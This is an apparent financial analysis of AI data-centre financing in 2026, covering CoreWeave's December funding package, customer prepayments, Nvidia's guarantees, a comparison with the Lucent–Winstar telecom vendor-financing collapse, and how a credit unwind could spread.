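On 7 December CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new money, none of it from unsecured bonds. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, separated the total into its parts:

| Source | Amount | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Loan secured on GPUs and a Meta contract | $4.35bn | 3 percentage points above SOFR, up from 2.25 in March |
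| Shares and warrants sold to Jane Street | $3bn | $60 for one share and one warrant |
| Shares sold on the open market | About $0.65bn | Market price |
| Prepayment from a new customer | More than $1.5bn | Future service |

CoreWeave could probably have sold more bonds if it had been willing to pay around 16%. But in CICC's model, a five-year GPU project returns about 15% before financing costs, so a project funded mostly at 16% would lose money. A high enough interest rate therefore limits a company that borrows to grow, much as it would if lenders refused to lend.

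Lenders with first claim on Meta's payments were still willing to lend at a slightly higher margin, but those relying on CoreWeave's own ability to pay wanted far more. One weak borrower therefore lost affordable access to one kind of credit. This was milder than even the mildest form of credit unwind, in which weak borrowers lose access altogether.

The buyer also effectively paid less than $60 for each share. CoreWeave described that price as a 25% premium to the market price, but each share came with a warrant to buy another at $95 until December 2031. Cape Fear Advisors values the warrant at roughly $18 to $32, which leaves $28 to $42 for the share itself, or 13% to 42% less than its last market price of $47.94.

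The buyer was Jane Street, a trading firm that had agreed in April to buy $6 billion of cloud services from CoreWeave. It had also invested $1 billion in CoreWeave earlier in the year, so it has now put in $4 billion in total. The customer is funding the seller here, the reverse of vendor financing.

CoreWeave says it has funded its existing contracts through 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). That would make a cash crisis in 2027 much less likely. But CoreWeave would need more money for new contracts, and it still depends on customers paying what they have promised.

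### Customers as lenders

CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits between November 2026 and early 2027, nearly as much as the whole December package. More than $3 billion of this was for equipment already running. Customers had prepaid on 70% of its deals in 2026, and some had paid for the full contract in advance.

A prepayment works like a loan that the neocloud repays in computing time. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract at $400 million a year and pays half of the $1.2 billion total upfront. The neocloud gets $600 million to spend on chips, but only $200 million a year after that. If running costs are $120 million a year, it has $80 million a year left for lenders, instead of the $280 million it would have had without the prepayment. Unless it used the prepayment to borrow less, it will struggle to repay its loans.

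Customer prepayments are cheap funding if the customer doesn't ask for a lower price in return. Global Data Center Hub found no disclosed price concessions, though buyers had little bargaining power while chips were scarce. Customers can demand refunds in some cases, such as long delays.

Prepayments still depend on outside funding if the customer has to raise the money. Meta can prepay out of its advertising revenue, but OpenAI's revenue covers only about half of its spending, so its investors would indirectly be funding CoreWeave. In a harsher unwind, when labs that lose money struggle to find investors, a neocloud could lose its lenders and many of its prepayments at the same time.

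### Nebius and Oracle

CoreWeave's high leverage is typical of neoclouds. CICC projected that net debt at four listed neoclouds would average about 7.5 times EBITDA in 2026, compared with 0.1 times at six large technology companies. At the end of 2025, the neoclouds' liabilities were about 84% of their assets, compared with 45% for the larger companies.

Lenders charge some neoclouds more than others. In September, Nebius was paying 2.5 percentage points above SOFR while CoreWeave was paying 5.5, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%*. On a $1 billion loan, that difference would save Nebius $30 million a year. But CoreWeave has also borrowed at 2.25 points against a Meta contract and at 13 points against contracts with weaker customers, so the difference could depend as much on the customers as on the neoclouds.

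Oracle is a much larger borrower. Its accounts for the year to May 2025, before most of its borrowing for AI, provide a useful baseline:

| | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | Oracle, year to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $46.9bn | $92.6bn |
| Debt divided by annual revenue | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 23% | 6% |
| Interest cover | 0.45 | 4.9 |

CoreWeave's annual revenue in the table is four times its third-quarter figure. Oracle owed twice as much but could easily pay its interest, because its software business is large and profitable.

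Oracle then sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026. If all of that added to its debt at 6% interest and its profit stayed the same, its interest cover would fall to about 2.9. That would be a large drop for two bond sales, though still far above CoreWeave's cover.

Oracle also depends heavily on one financially weak customer. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57 billion in the year to May 2025. If OpenAI failed, Oracle could probably still pay the interest on its debt with income from its software business.

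### How far contracts protect CoreWeave

CoreWeave's defenders argue that demand is growing and that the company borrows against contracts customers have already signed. Evan Schlossman of Neostellar Capital, which owns a stake in CoreWeave, said in October that the critics were wrong (Edwards, 2026, *Fortune*).

The evidence of demand is strong. CoreWeave's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, rose from about $104 billion to $132.5 billion in the third quarter. Management said that prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, and that older chips were earning 30% to 50% more than in the second quarter. The company's forecasts for the fourth quarter imply adjusted operating income of $747 million to $847 million against interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion, which would raise interest cover to between 0.65 and 0.81. If cover kept improving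 at that pace, adjusted operating income would exceed interest in 2027.

But growing demand means neoclouds need more money before they make any profit from it. CoreWeave had contracted for more than 4.6 GW of power by the end of September and was using just over 1.7 GW. At CICC's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, equipping the other 2.9 GW would cost about $87 billion, though CoreWeave has already paid for some of this. In November it raised its forecasts for revenue and capital spending, but not for the power it would be using by the end of the year.

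The claim that debt is matched to contracts applies only to some of the loans secured on GPUs. The August loan is an exception because it lasts about two years longer than its customers' contracts. The parent's bonds depend on the cash left over from all its projects, which can disappear quickly. A 10% drop in third-quarter revenue, with costs unchanged, would have wiped out nearly all of the company's adjusted operating income.

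The outcome therefore depends on a few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. CoreWeave has since signed many other customers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, but large contracts still dominate. OpenAI had committed up to $22.4 billion by September 2025, or 17% of the current backlog, and the Meta contracts behind the March loan were worth at least another 14%. Both shares are approximate, because CoreWeave has already delivered some of the service and may have signed more contracts with either company.

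OpenAI's contracts are the weaker backing for CoreWeave's debt because, if investors stopped funding OpenAI, CoreWeave could lose revenue and expected prepayments at the same time. Its bonds would then probably be even harder to refinance than they were in November.

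## The telecom vendor-financing collapse and how far the comparison holds

Equipment makers last financed their customers on a comparable scale in the late 1990s, when Lucent, Nortel and Cisco lent to new telephone and internet companies. Many of those companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2002, and their suppliers lost both the loans and the customers. Critics of vendor financing in AI often cite this collapse. Defenders reply that data centres are full, whereas most fibre-optic cable carried no traffic in 2001.

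### Why equipment makers became lenders

Before 1996, most Americans had only one local telephone company. The Telecommunications Act of that year opened local markets to competition and made the established companies lease parts of their networks to rivals. Hundreds of new carriers appeared. They needed switches, cables and radio equipment before they had many customers, and few banks wanted to lend the full cost to companies with so little revenue.

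Telecom equipment makers lent new carriers the money to buy their equipment, because a carrier would often choose whichever supplier offered the most credit. Lucent, which AT&T had spun off in 1996, was also under pressure to keep growing.

Everyone involved also expected heavy traffic. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments*, a short history of earlier booms, mentions the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. Researchers later found that for most of the boom it had doubled about once a year, or eightfold in three years. A network built for the claimed growth would have had around 250 times the capacity it needed.

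By September 2000, Lucent had promised customers roughly $8 billion of financing, equal to about 24% of its $34 billion annual revenue. Customers had drawn only part of it. Nortel and Cisco had promised less, probably between $2 billion and $4 billion each.

When a supplier delivered equipment, it normally recorded the whole sale as revenue and its loan to the customer as an asset. Promises to lend more appeared only in the notes to its accounts. If it lent a customer the full $100 million price of equipment that cost $60 million to make, it reported a $40 million profit even though its cash fell by $60 million. If the customer later repaid only $10 million, the supplier had to write off the other $90 million. Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years.

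### Lucent and Winstar

Winstar Communications sold telephone service and was building a global broadband network. Its dispute with Lucent is unusually well documented because the bankruptcy judge heard 39 witnesses over 21 days before ruling in Rosenthal (2005), *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc.* The appeal ruling, Sloviter (2009), *In re Winstar Communications*, recounts the bankruptcy judge's findings.

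Lucent gave Winstar a $2 billion credit line in October 1998, secured on nearly everything Winstar owned. In return, Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. If Winstar needed something Lucent couldn't supply, Lucent had to finance its purchase from another company. Nvidia got stricter terms than these in Ohio, where the campus it is backing will host only its systems.

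At first this worked well. Lucent's credit supported Winstar, a young company, until ordinary investors would fund it. By May 2000 Winstar had raised almost $1 billion from shareholders and $1.6 billion from bonds, and banks had agreed to lend it another $1.15 billion. It repaid the roughly $1.2 billion it owed Lucent.

But Lucent wanted to keep a good customer, so it immediately offered Winstar another $2 billion line, of which Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time. Lucent now had a weaker claim on Winstar's assets, so it protected itself with two conditions. It could tell Winstar to refinance if the loans passed $500 million, and any additional money the banks lent Winstar had to go to Lucent.

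Lucent then started using Winstar to meet its own sales targets. Winstar bought about eight times as much from Lucent in the last month of a quarter as in other months, and some of the goods never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, Lucent proposed a $25 million software sale that grew to $135 million in less than nine days. Less than $20 million of the software was of any value to Winstar. Lucent helped fund the purchase with credits to Winstar, which the companies postdated so that Lucent could count nearly the whole sale as revenue that quarter. Lucent later conceded that this was improper.

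These purchases pushed the loans past $500 million. Rosenthal found that Lucent deliberately delayed the refinancing notice, which would have alerted everyone to Winstar's condition, until other investors had put in new money. Siemens, a Lucent competitor, agreed to lend Winstar $200 million. Winstar asked to keep at least half, but Lucent threatened to stop lending, and on 7 December Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million. By March 2001 Lucent was refusing to pay a Winstar subsidiary about $62 million for work on the network. Winstar filed for bankruptcy on 18 April and sued Lucent the same day.

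American law lets a bankruptcy trustee recover some payments that a failing company made to a creditor in the 90 days before it filed, so that one creditor doesn't do better than the rest. If the creditor was an "insider", the period is a year. Winstar made the $188.2 million payment to Lucent 132 days before it filed, so the trustee could recover it only if Lucent was an insider.

Lucent argued that a lender was an insider only if it controlled the debtor's daily business, and that it had only driven a hard bargain in which Winstar also won concessions. The appeals court agreed that a lender may press for repayment without becoming an insider. But Lucent had also made Winstar buy things it didn't need. The court held that a close relationship without arm's-length dealing was enough to make Lucent an insider, so the trustee could take the money back.

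Winstar is an extreme case, and many vendor loans failed simply because the customer ran out of cash. No court or regulator has found that Nvidia forced unwanted purchases on a customer. But the pressure on Lucent came from quarterly sales targets, which every listed chipmaker has, and a supplier that controls a customer's credit is in a good position to act on that pressure.

### What happened to the fibre

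*Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom* (Thoelcke, 2026) describes how the telecom industry collapsed. Carriers built far more capacity than customers would pay for, then cut prices to fill it. When their revenue no longer covered their interest, they defaulted and stopped ordering equipment. Between the start of 2000 and the end of 2002, Cisco's shares fell 76% and shares of the fibre maker Corning fell 92%.

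Unsold inventory was a bigger problem for Cisco than bad loans. In 2001 it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and products it had lined up for customers who were no longer buying. Nvidia has a similar exposure. By October 2026 it had promised to buy $390 billion from its suppliers. If all of that went into products sold at its current margin of about 75%, it would support roughly $1.5 trillion of sales, or more than three years' worth at the latest quarterly pace. Some of these commitments probably stretch over several years or cover other things, but a sudden drop in orders could cost Nvidia more through its suppliers than through its customers.

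Less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was in use, according to estimates from 2001 and 2002. That figure overstates the waste. Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so builders laid many more strands than they needed rather than dig again later. Engineers had also learned to send dozens of colours of light down a single strand, which multiplied the capacity of those already in use.

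Wholesale prices on the busiest routes fell by more than 90% within a few years, while traffic kept growing. If traffic doubles while the price per unit falls by 60%, revenue drops by a fifth, so carriers could go bankrupt even though people used their networks more every year.

New owners bought the networks for very little:

- **Winstar:** the telephone company IDT paid about $42.5 million for its main assets in December 2001. That was around 1% of the $3.75 billion that Winstar had raised from shareholders, bondholders and banks by May 2000.
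- **Global Crossing:** a Singaporean company paid $250 million for 61.5% of it in 2003, which valued the whole at about $400 million. It had reported $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy.
- **Tyco's undersea network:** the Indian carrier VSNL agreed in 2004 to pay $130 million for cables that had cost more than $2 billion.

Investment took much longer to recover. American telecom companies' annual capital spending fell by about half between 2000 and 2003, and two decades later it was still below its 2000 level, even before adjusting for inflation.

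Internet users gained most from the crash. The new owners had paid so little for their networks that they could sell capacity cheaply and still make money, which helped make services such as streaming video affordable. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust may not spread its benefits as widely, because hyperscalers may be able to capture much of the gain from AI, either by charging model developers for infrastructure or by buying up assets after a crash. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could partly offset this, because they would remain available even if the companies that trained them failed.

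### The size of the two booms

In its November 2026 report, the Fed expects AI investment to overtake the pace of the 1990s telecom cycle soon, according to 樊. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported that the comparison uses cash spent on capital investment.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares a longer period and finds a much larger gap, with the projected AI buildout about four and a half times the size of the telecom boom as a share of GDP. Even if companies spent half as much as projected, the AI boom would be more than twice the size of the telecom boom, though smaller than the railways. The March draft also gives 1.1% of GDP a year for electrification between 1905 and 1925, and 1.6% for the interstate highways between 1956 and 1973. In Fortune (2026), the financial historian Liaquat Ahamed put AI spending at 2% to 3% of GDP.

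How fragile a large boom is depends largely on who pays for it. The carriers of the 1990s borrowed heavily from early on. AI's builders started with more of their own money, but that advantage is shrinking. Chipmakers still fund their expansion internally, while data-centre builders rely more on debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

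### How much the sellers have promised

Lucent's promises to customers were worth about 24% of its annual revenue. Nvidia's $118 billion guarantee ceiling is 30% of its annualized revenue, and adding the cloud backstops that don't fit under the ceiling raises the share to at least 36%. The annualized figure is about $390 billion, scaled up from about $294 billion for the first nine months of Nvidia's financial year. That nine-month total includes the $81.6 billion that *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026) gives for the first quarter.

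By this measure Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did, even without counting the $58.1 billion it spent on other companies' shares in those nine months. Both figures are maximums, and Lucent's included credit that customers had not yet drawn. Much of Nvidia's guarantee won't take effect until the Ohio leases begin, and Nvidia's revenue could be much higher or lower by then.

Nvidia is far better able to pay than Lucent was. At the current pace, Nvidia's operations would generate enough cash in a year to cover all these promises. Lucent's operations generated little cash even when it reported high profits, partly because customers were paying with money Lucent had lent them.

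But Nvidia's promises are much more concentrated. Under the later credit line, Winstar could owe Lucent up to $1 billion at a time, or about 3% of Lucent's revenue. The Ohio guarantee, which covers OpenAI's rent, is capped at 27% of Nvidia's revenue. A telecom supplier could survive the failure of one customer like Winstar, and got into trouble because so many similar customers failed together, whereas the failure of a single customer could be a serious problem for Nvidia.

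### Loans, shares and guarantees

Lucent mostly lent money, while Nvidia mostly buys shares and guarantees other people's loans. OpenAI never has to repay Nvidia's $30 billion investment, so that investment can't push OpenAI into bankruptcy the way Lucent's refinancing notice could have pushed Winstar. But if OpenAI fails, shareholders like Nvidia are paid last, whereas Lucent had a claim on some equipment.

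When a supplier guarantees a customer's loan, someone else is the lender. If a customer gets into trouble, a supplier that is also the lender has good reason to be patient, because it can extend the loan and hope to keep selling. A landlord or bank with Nvidia's guarantee has less reason to wait, since Nvidia has to pay if the customer doesn't.

Parts of Nvidia's industry are closer to Lucent's position than this suggests. 樊 reports that, according to the Fed, GPU makers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure customers' loans. This is another wrong-way risk, because second-hand prices tend to fall when new chips are hardest to sell.

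### Full buildings and scarce power

North American data centres are nearly full, unlike the empty telecom networks of 2001. Yicai reported in July 2026 that about 1% of North American data-centre space was vacant, and that tenants had leased 92% of the American capacity under construction. Both figures come from the property firm JLL.

Data-centre leasing figures aren't directly comparable with figures for unused fibre, because a leased data centre counts as occupied even if the chips inside are idle, and a lease on an unfinished building reflects what the tenant expects to need. Carriers in the 1990s also signed long-term contracts for each other's capacity. Chip rental rates are better evidence of actual use. They rose in autumn 2026, but early December reports of unsold Nvidia servers suggest the market may be loosening.

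AI builders also face limits that fibre companies didn't. Pat Tschosik of the investment research firm NDR told Yicai that data centres take two to five years to build. Bank of America expects the United States to need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity over five years, while regulated utilities add only about 93 GW. Building 20 times too much capacity is hard when there isn't enough electricity for what people have already ordered. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that such shortages could make existing data centres more valuable by limiting competition. They also put lenders at risk, because a project that can't get power or chips on time may not earn enough to repay its loan.

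Capacity can still grow without new buildings. Telecom operators got more out of existing fibre by sending more colours of light down each strand, and better software, such as St. Amant and colleagues' method of grouping requests, can get more out of existing chips.

### Which customers resemble Winstar

Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" and recommend judging each part of the AI industry separately. That approach works well for the buyers because Alphabet and Meta have profitable businesses that could cover losses on AI. Thoelcke therefore expects a demand shortfall to hurt their shareholders more than their lenders.

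Thoelcke considers Oracle and CoreWeave the most similar to the old telecom companies. Oracle invested $28.5 billion in the quarter to August 2026, $5.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Its long-term debt alone had reached $117.7 billion, compared with the $92.6 billion it owed in total in May 2025. CoreWeave had $87 billion of liabilities and only $4 billion of equity, so a fall of less than 5% in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity on paper. It nearly doubled its equity by selling shares in December.

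The AI labs are harder to compare with the new telecom carriers. Anthropic's revenue covers its costs if stock-based pay is left out, which was true of few of those carriers. OpenAI's revenue covers only about half of its costs, and it has to keep raising money, as Winstar did. Revenue alone wouldn't make either lab safe. WorldCom had more than $30 billion in annual revenue and still went bankrupt in 2002, after hiding billions of dollars of costs.

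### Fibre lasts for decades and chips don't

Fibre laid in 1999 could still carry traffic 25 years later, and its owners increased its capacity by replacing the electronics at each end. Buyers who paid a few cents on the dollar for it in 2002 could therefore wait years for demand to catch up.

AI chips stay useful for only four to six years. Suppose demand disappears and a new 1 GW campus stands idle for three years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark, the computing equipment costs $28 billion and the buildings and power cost $13 billion. If the equipment lasts six years and the rest lasts 30, and both lose value at a steady rate, the owner loses $14 billion on the equipment and $1.3 billion on the rest. That is 37% of the original cost, compared with 10% for a fibre network that lasts 30 years. If the chips last only four years, the loss is 54%.

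The buildings and grid connections are therefore the closest thing AI has to dark fibre. They would still be useful to whoever bought them after a crash, but they make up only about a third of the cost, and the new owner would soon have to buy more chips.

One advantage of chips' short lives is that a glut wouldn't last as long. If chips last five years, owners have to replace about a fifth of them every year to keep the same capacity. Unused fibre held back new orders for much longer, so a chipmaker that survived a crash might recover faster than Corning did.

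### The two periods side by side

The telecom figures for Lucent's finances and fibre use are approximate.

| Condition | Telecom, around 2000 | AI, late 2026 | AI compared with telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, average share of US GDP | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 3.6% (2025–2032, projected) | More dangerous |
| Main supplier's promises to customers, share of its revenue | 24% (Lucent) | 30% to 36% (Nvidia) | More dangerous |
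| Supplier's exposure to one customer, share of its revenue | 3% (Winstar) | 27% (OpenAI, guarantee only) | More dangerous |
| Supplier's cash from operations | Little | $74bn in six months | Safer |
| Main form of support | Loans | Shares and guarantees | Safer for customers, mixed for suppliers |
| Use of capacity | Under 5% of long-distance fibre in use | About 1% of data-centre space vacant | Safer so far |
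| Limits on new supply | Few | Electricity, chips and construction time | Safer |
| Useful life | Decades for fibre | Four to six years for chips, decades for buildings | More dangerous |
| Buyers | Many new carriers and some large ones | A few hyperscalers and labs, plus neoclouds | Depends on which buyer fails |
| Customers' revenue | Often too low to cover costs | Covers about half of OpenAI's costs and all of Anthropic's before stock pay | Depends on future demand |

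Some rows matter more than others. Nvidia's cash is its best protection, but a slump would shrink it. Full data centres are good evidence of demand in 2026 but weak evidence of demand in the 2030s, when the labs will still be paying for capacity they have already ordered.

*Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* points to a worrying similarity between the two booms. It cites a 2018 analysis in which demand for compute doubled every 3.4 months, almost the same rate as in the claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. But that analysis measured the computing power used in the largest training runs, so it showed how quickly labs were willing to increase their spending and gave little evidence of how much their users would pay.

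Tschosik described three ways the data-centre boom could end: too much supply, as in 1999; falling demand, as in 2022, when businesses cut their cloud spending; or a loss of funding, as in 2008. In July there was no sign of oversupply, since vacancy was low and construction times were long. Yicai reported that he tracked funding by capital spending as a share of operating cash flow, and expected investors to become less friendly as that share approached 100%. Amazon was already close to that level, while the large cloud companies together were at about 70%. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, which include Meta and Oracle, the five hyperscalers were on course to pass 100% in 2026. The AI build-out could therefore run short of money while its data centres were still full, whereas the telecom boom ended in oversupply.

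## How a credit unwind would spread

Lenders usually cut off the weakest borrowers first. Whether they then cut off others depends on how badly the first failures hurt the companies that supplied the failed borrowers, rented to them or guaranteed their obligations. A credit unwind in AI could therefore stop at any of three levels.

### Three levels and their signs

| Level | Who loses access to credit | Sign in the debt markets | Sign in spending plans |
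|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neoclouds and developers without a strong tenant or guarantor | None of them sells a bond or a chip loan for three months, while loans backed by Meta's or Microsoft's contracts still sell | Neoclouds cut their forecasts for capital spending |
| 2 | Every borrower below investment grade, and labs that lose money | High-yield bonds for AI stop selling, and private credit funds stop lending to AI projects | A lab like OpenAI fails to complete a funding round and cuts its compute plan |
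| 3 | Hyperscalers, which also cut spending from their own cash | Big technology companies withdraw bond sales or pay far more than usual | At least two of the five largest forecast lower capital spending than the year before |

The cut-offs of three months and two companies are arbitrary, but without them any bad week in the bond market could count as an unwind.

By these tests, the stress of autumn 2026 fell short of level 1, because CoreWeave could still have sold bonds at a yield of around 16%. The wider market was calmer. According to 樊, the Fed's November report found that the extra yield over government debt had risen slightly for high-yield bonds and barely changed for investment-grade bonds. Private credit was under more strain. Shares in business development companies, which raise money from investors and lend it mostly to mid-sized firms, had fallen, and funds were limiting withdrawals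 as more money left than came in.

Levels 1 and 2 overlap somewhat because some loans are safer than the companies that arrange them. At level 2, a neocloud with a Meta contract could probably still get an investment-grade loan for 90% of the cost of its chips, but it would have to find the other 10% itself and couldn't raise it in the bond market.

### What could start it

Fed officials talk most about disappointing revenue. Almost all participants in the Fed's October meeting raised the risk that returns on AI investment would fall short of investors' expectations, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the minutes, and Fed staff warned that circular financing could amplify the losses. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI has cut its estimate of annualised revenue by $20 billion, while Anthropic has beaten the revenue targets in its deal with Google.

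Cheaper AI could hurt lenders even if people use more of it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, estimated how quickly usage must grow for new data centres to pay for themselves. Announced plans would increase capacity about 2.6-fold by 2029. Matsuoka assumes that the data a chip has to move for each token (the unit of text that models read and write) falls by 30% a year. After three years, each token would need only 34% as much capacity. Filling the data centres would then take about 7.6 times as many tokens (2.6 ÷ 0.34), so usage would have to nearly double every year. If the data moved per token fell by only 15% a year, usage would have to grow by about 60% a year.

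The owners of the chips also need some customers to pay high prices. Matsuoka notes that GLM-5.2, a free-to-download Chinese model released in June 2026, matches leading paid models on some coding tests at about a sixth of the price. If such models lower the price of the best ones, and memory chips stay scarce, chips bought in 2028 and 2029 would need premium customers for 21% to 38% of their usage. Matsuoka considers 10% to 20% plausible. The Ohio campus that Nvidia has guaranteed falls in this group, since its leases begin in 2028. If premium prices hold, the worst-placed owners are instead those who bought in 2026, when memory was most expensive.

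Matsuoka puts the chance of this kind of crash at 25%, but that is a judgement about scenarios that the model can't really test. Chip rents rose through November, which suggests that efficiency had not yet grown faster than demand.

Higher interest rates are the trigger closest to happening. The Fed raised rates in September 2026 and held them at 3.75% to 4% in October. Its officials expect further increases, and two raised the possibility of a half-point rise, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026). Long-term rates have climbed too. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* put the recent peak in the 30-year Treasury yield at 5.31%, the highest since 2007. Another speaker attributed the rise partly to AI companies, whose bonds compete with the government's for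 the same buyers. Many Fed officials also think the AI buildout is adding to inflation, so the buildout is helping to raise its own borrowing costs.

The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, published in May, describes two ways higher interest rates could hurt. Heavily indebted companies pay more when they refinance, and older fixed-rate loans lose value, which can leave the lenders holding them with less to lend. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments told DW that rates might matter more to AI than the availability of capital, because AI's profits lie far in the future. Distant profits do lose more of their present value when rates rise. If the rate investors use to discount future profits rises from 5% to 7%, $100 due in two years loses about 4% of its present value, while $100 due in ten years loses 17%.

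Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has argued that AI investment is less sensitive to interest rates than most investment because companies fund it with equity, according to Particle News' *AI spending props up US growth as bubble warnings mount*. That argument is weaker now that hyperscalers borrow hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

A guarantor could also pull back, as Nvidia did in August when it paused some deals. Pulling back wouldn't cancel guarantees the company had already signed, so it would mainly threaten projects that haven't yet raised their money.

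Delays are a slower threat. A data centre that opens late earns nothing while interest builds up, and some of CoreWeave's contracts let a customer cancel an order if the delay is long enough. Local opposition may make delays more common, since voters rejected data centres in the November midterms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*). According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus, has said it has no agreement with any government body on funding the power plants.

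A default by a large tenant would do the most damage because it would hit several lenders on the same day. Oracle, CoreWeave and the Ohio developer all count on OpenAI's rent. *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, by the AI Now Institute, a campaigning research group, argues that losses could cascade through the whole market because a handful of buyers account for so much of it. OpenAI has struggled to raise money but hasn't defaulted, and it would probably cut its orders long before it stopped paying rent.

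These triggers would tend to occur together. Higher interest rates make investors less patient with a lab that loses money, and a lab short of money is more likely to use a construction delay as an excuse to cancel.

### From one failed refinancing to the next

Suppose a neocloud has a $1 billion bond coming due and $1 billion set aside for new chips. The trouble could spread like this:

1. Nobody will buy a new bond, so the neocloud repays the old one with the money for the chips.
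2. It cancels its orders. With lenders advancing 90% of the cost, its $1 billion would have bought $10 billion of equipment, so suppliers lose ten times as much in sales as the neocloud was short.
3. Another neocloud has no cash to fall back on and defaults. Its lenders take the chips and sell them or rent them to anyone who will pay.
4. The extra supply pushes down rents, which lowers the resale value of similar chips everywhere.
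5. Lenders respond by advancing less on new loans, say 70% of the cost instead of 90%.
6. The chipmaker loses more sales. Meanwhile, cloud companies with unsold capacity ask it to honour its backstops, so it has less money and less appetite for supporting the next neocloud that cannot refinance.

The fifth step is more powerful than it looks. The equipment a company can buy is

purchases = own money ÷ (1 − advance rate)

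If lenders finance 90% of the price, a buyer can use $1 billion of its own money to buy $10 billion of equipment. At 70%, it can buy $3.3 billion, and at 50%, $2 billion. A cut from 90% to 70% therefore reduces what the buyer can purchase by two-thirds, even if no lender leaves the market.

Economists have studied this kind of spiral for decades. Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore gave the standard account in *Credit Cycles* (1997). In their model, companies borrow against an asset that they also use in production, such as land. When its price falls, they can borrow less, so they buy less of it, and the price falls again. If an initial drop of 10% causes a further drop half as large, and so on, the total is

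10% ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20%

If an initial 10% drop causes another four-fifths as large, and each later drop does the same, the drops add up to 50%. The strength of this feedback matters more than the size of the original shock.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why the price can fall so far. The best buyers for a specialised asset, such as an airliner, are usually other companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. If the whole industry is in trouble, those companies can't afford it, and it goes to an outsider who will pay much less.

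For chips, those buyers would be hyperscalers and healthy labs. At levels 1 and 2, hyperscalers still have cash, and as long as they want more capacity, they can buy or rent what failed neoclouds leave behind. Their demand limits how far prices fall. At level 3, hyperscalers are cutting back too, so their demand is likely to become too weak to support prices just when the most chips are for sale.

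The terms of loans secured on chips slow the spiral. An investor who borrows to buy shares may have to put up more cash the same day their price falls. CoreWeave's loan of May 2026 instead has a fixed repayment schedule and a formula for writing down the chips' value, so a fall in resale prices alone wouldn't seem to force early repayment. Falling prices would mostly hurt companies when they applied for new loans or tried to refinance old ones. The unwind would then probably take several quarters, giving stronger companies time to step in and more investors time to notice.

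The last step depends heavily on when the unwind happens. In 2027, most of what Nvidia would have to pay would come from its promises to rent unsold capacity, because the Ohio leases start later.

Private credit funds could spread the unwind from level 1 to level 2. If a fund loses money on neoclouds, its investors may ask for their money back, leaving the fund with less to lend to anyone, including developers who had no part in the losses. Unprofitable labs would be affected through their own investors, who would see neoclouds failing and question whether the labs could pay for what they had ordered.

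More would have to happen for the unwind to reach level 3. A hyperscaler that has built data centres for OpenAI would have to find another tenant or use the capacity itself. Its shareholders might then press it to stop building more, and it could decide to cut back without any panic among its own lenders.

### Who would lose money

Shareholders lose first, followed by the lenders who took the riskier slices of debt in return for higher interest. In AI, these lenders are mainly high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles, according to the Fed's November report as described by Lichtenberg. Many of them invest money from savers and policyholders. EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026) reports that private credit vehicles in the United States held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025,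 up from $240 billion in 2012, and that private debt funds accounted for $940 billion of it. Most of this money is not invested in AI. If these vehicles bore all of a $100 billion loss on AI loans, they would lose about 5% of their assets.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure. That is the amount connected with AI's financing, and it would be the loss only if every borrower failed and repaid nothing. An expected loss is

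exposure × chance of default × share lost after a default

The Fed's total includes lending to large technology companies and utilities, which rarely default. As a hypothetical example, suppose $800 billion went to strong borrowers with a 2% chance of default, and lenders lost 40% after a default. The expected loss would be $6.4 billion. If the other $200 billion went to weak borrowers with a 30% chance of default and a 50% loss, that would add $30 billion, for a total of less than 4% of the exposure. The result depends mostly on the share lent to weak borrowers. If that share were $400 billion instead of $200 billion, the expected loss would rise from about $36 billion to $65 billion.

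Banks also have some protection when they lend to funds instead of directly to a neocloud. If a fund makes $100 million of loans using $60 million from its investors and $40 million from a bank, and the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose half their money and the bank loses nothing. But the fund would then be unlikely to make new loans, so lending to AI companies could fall even if the banking system is safe.

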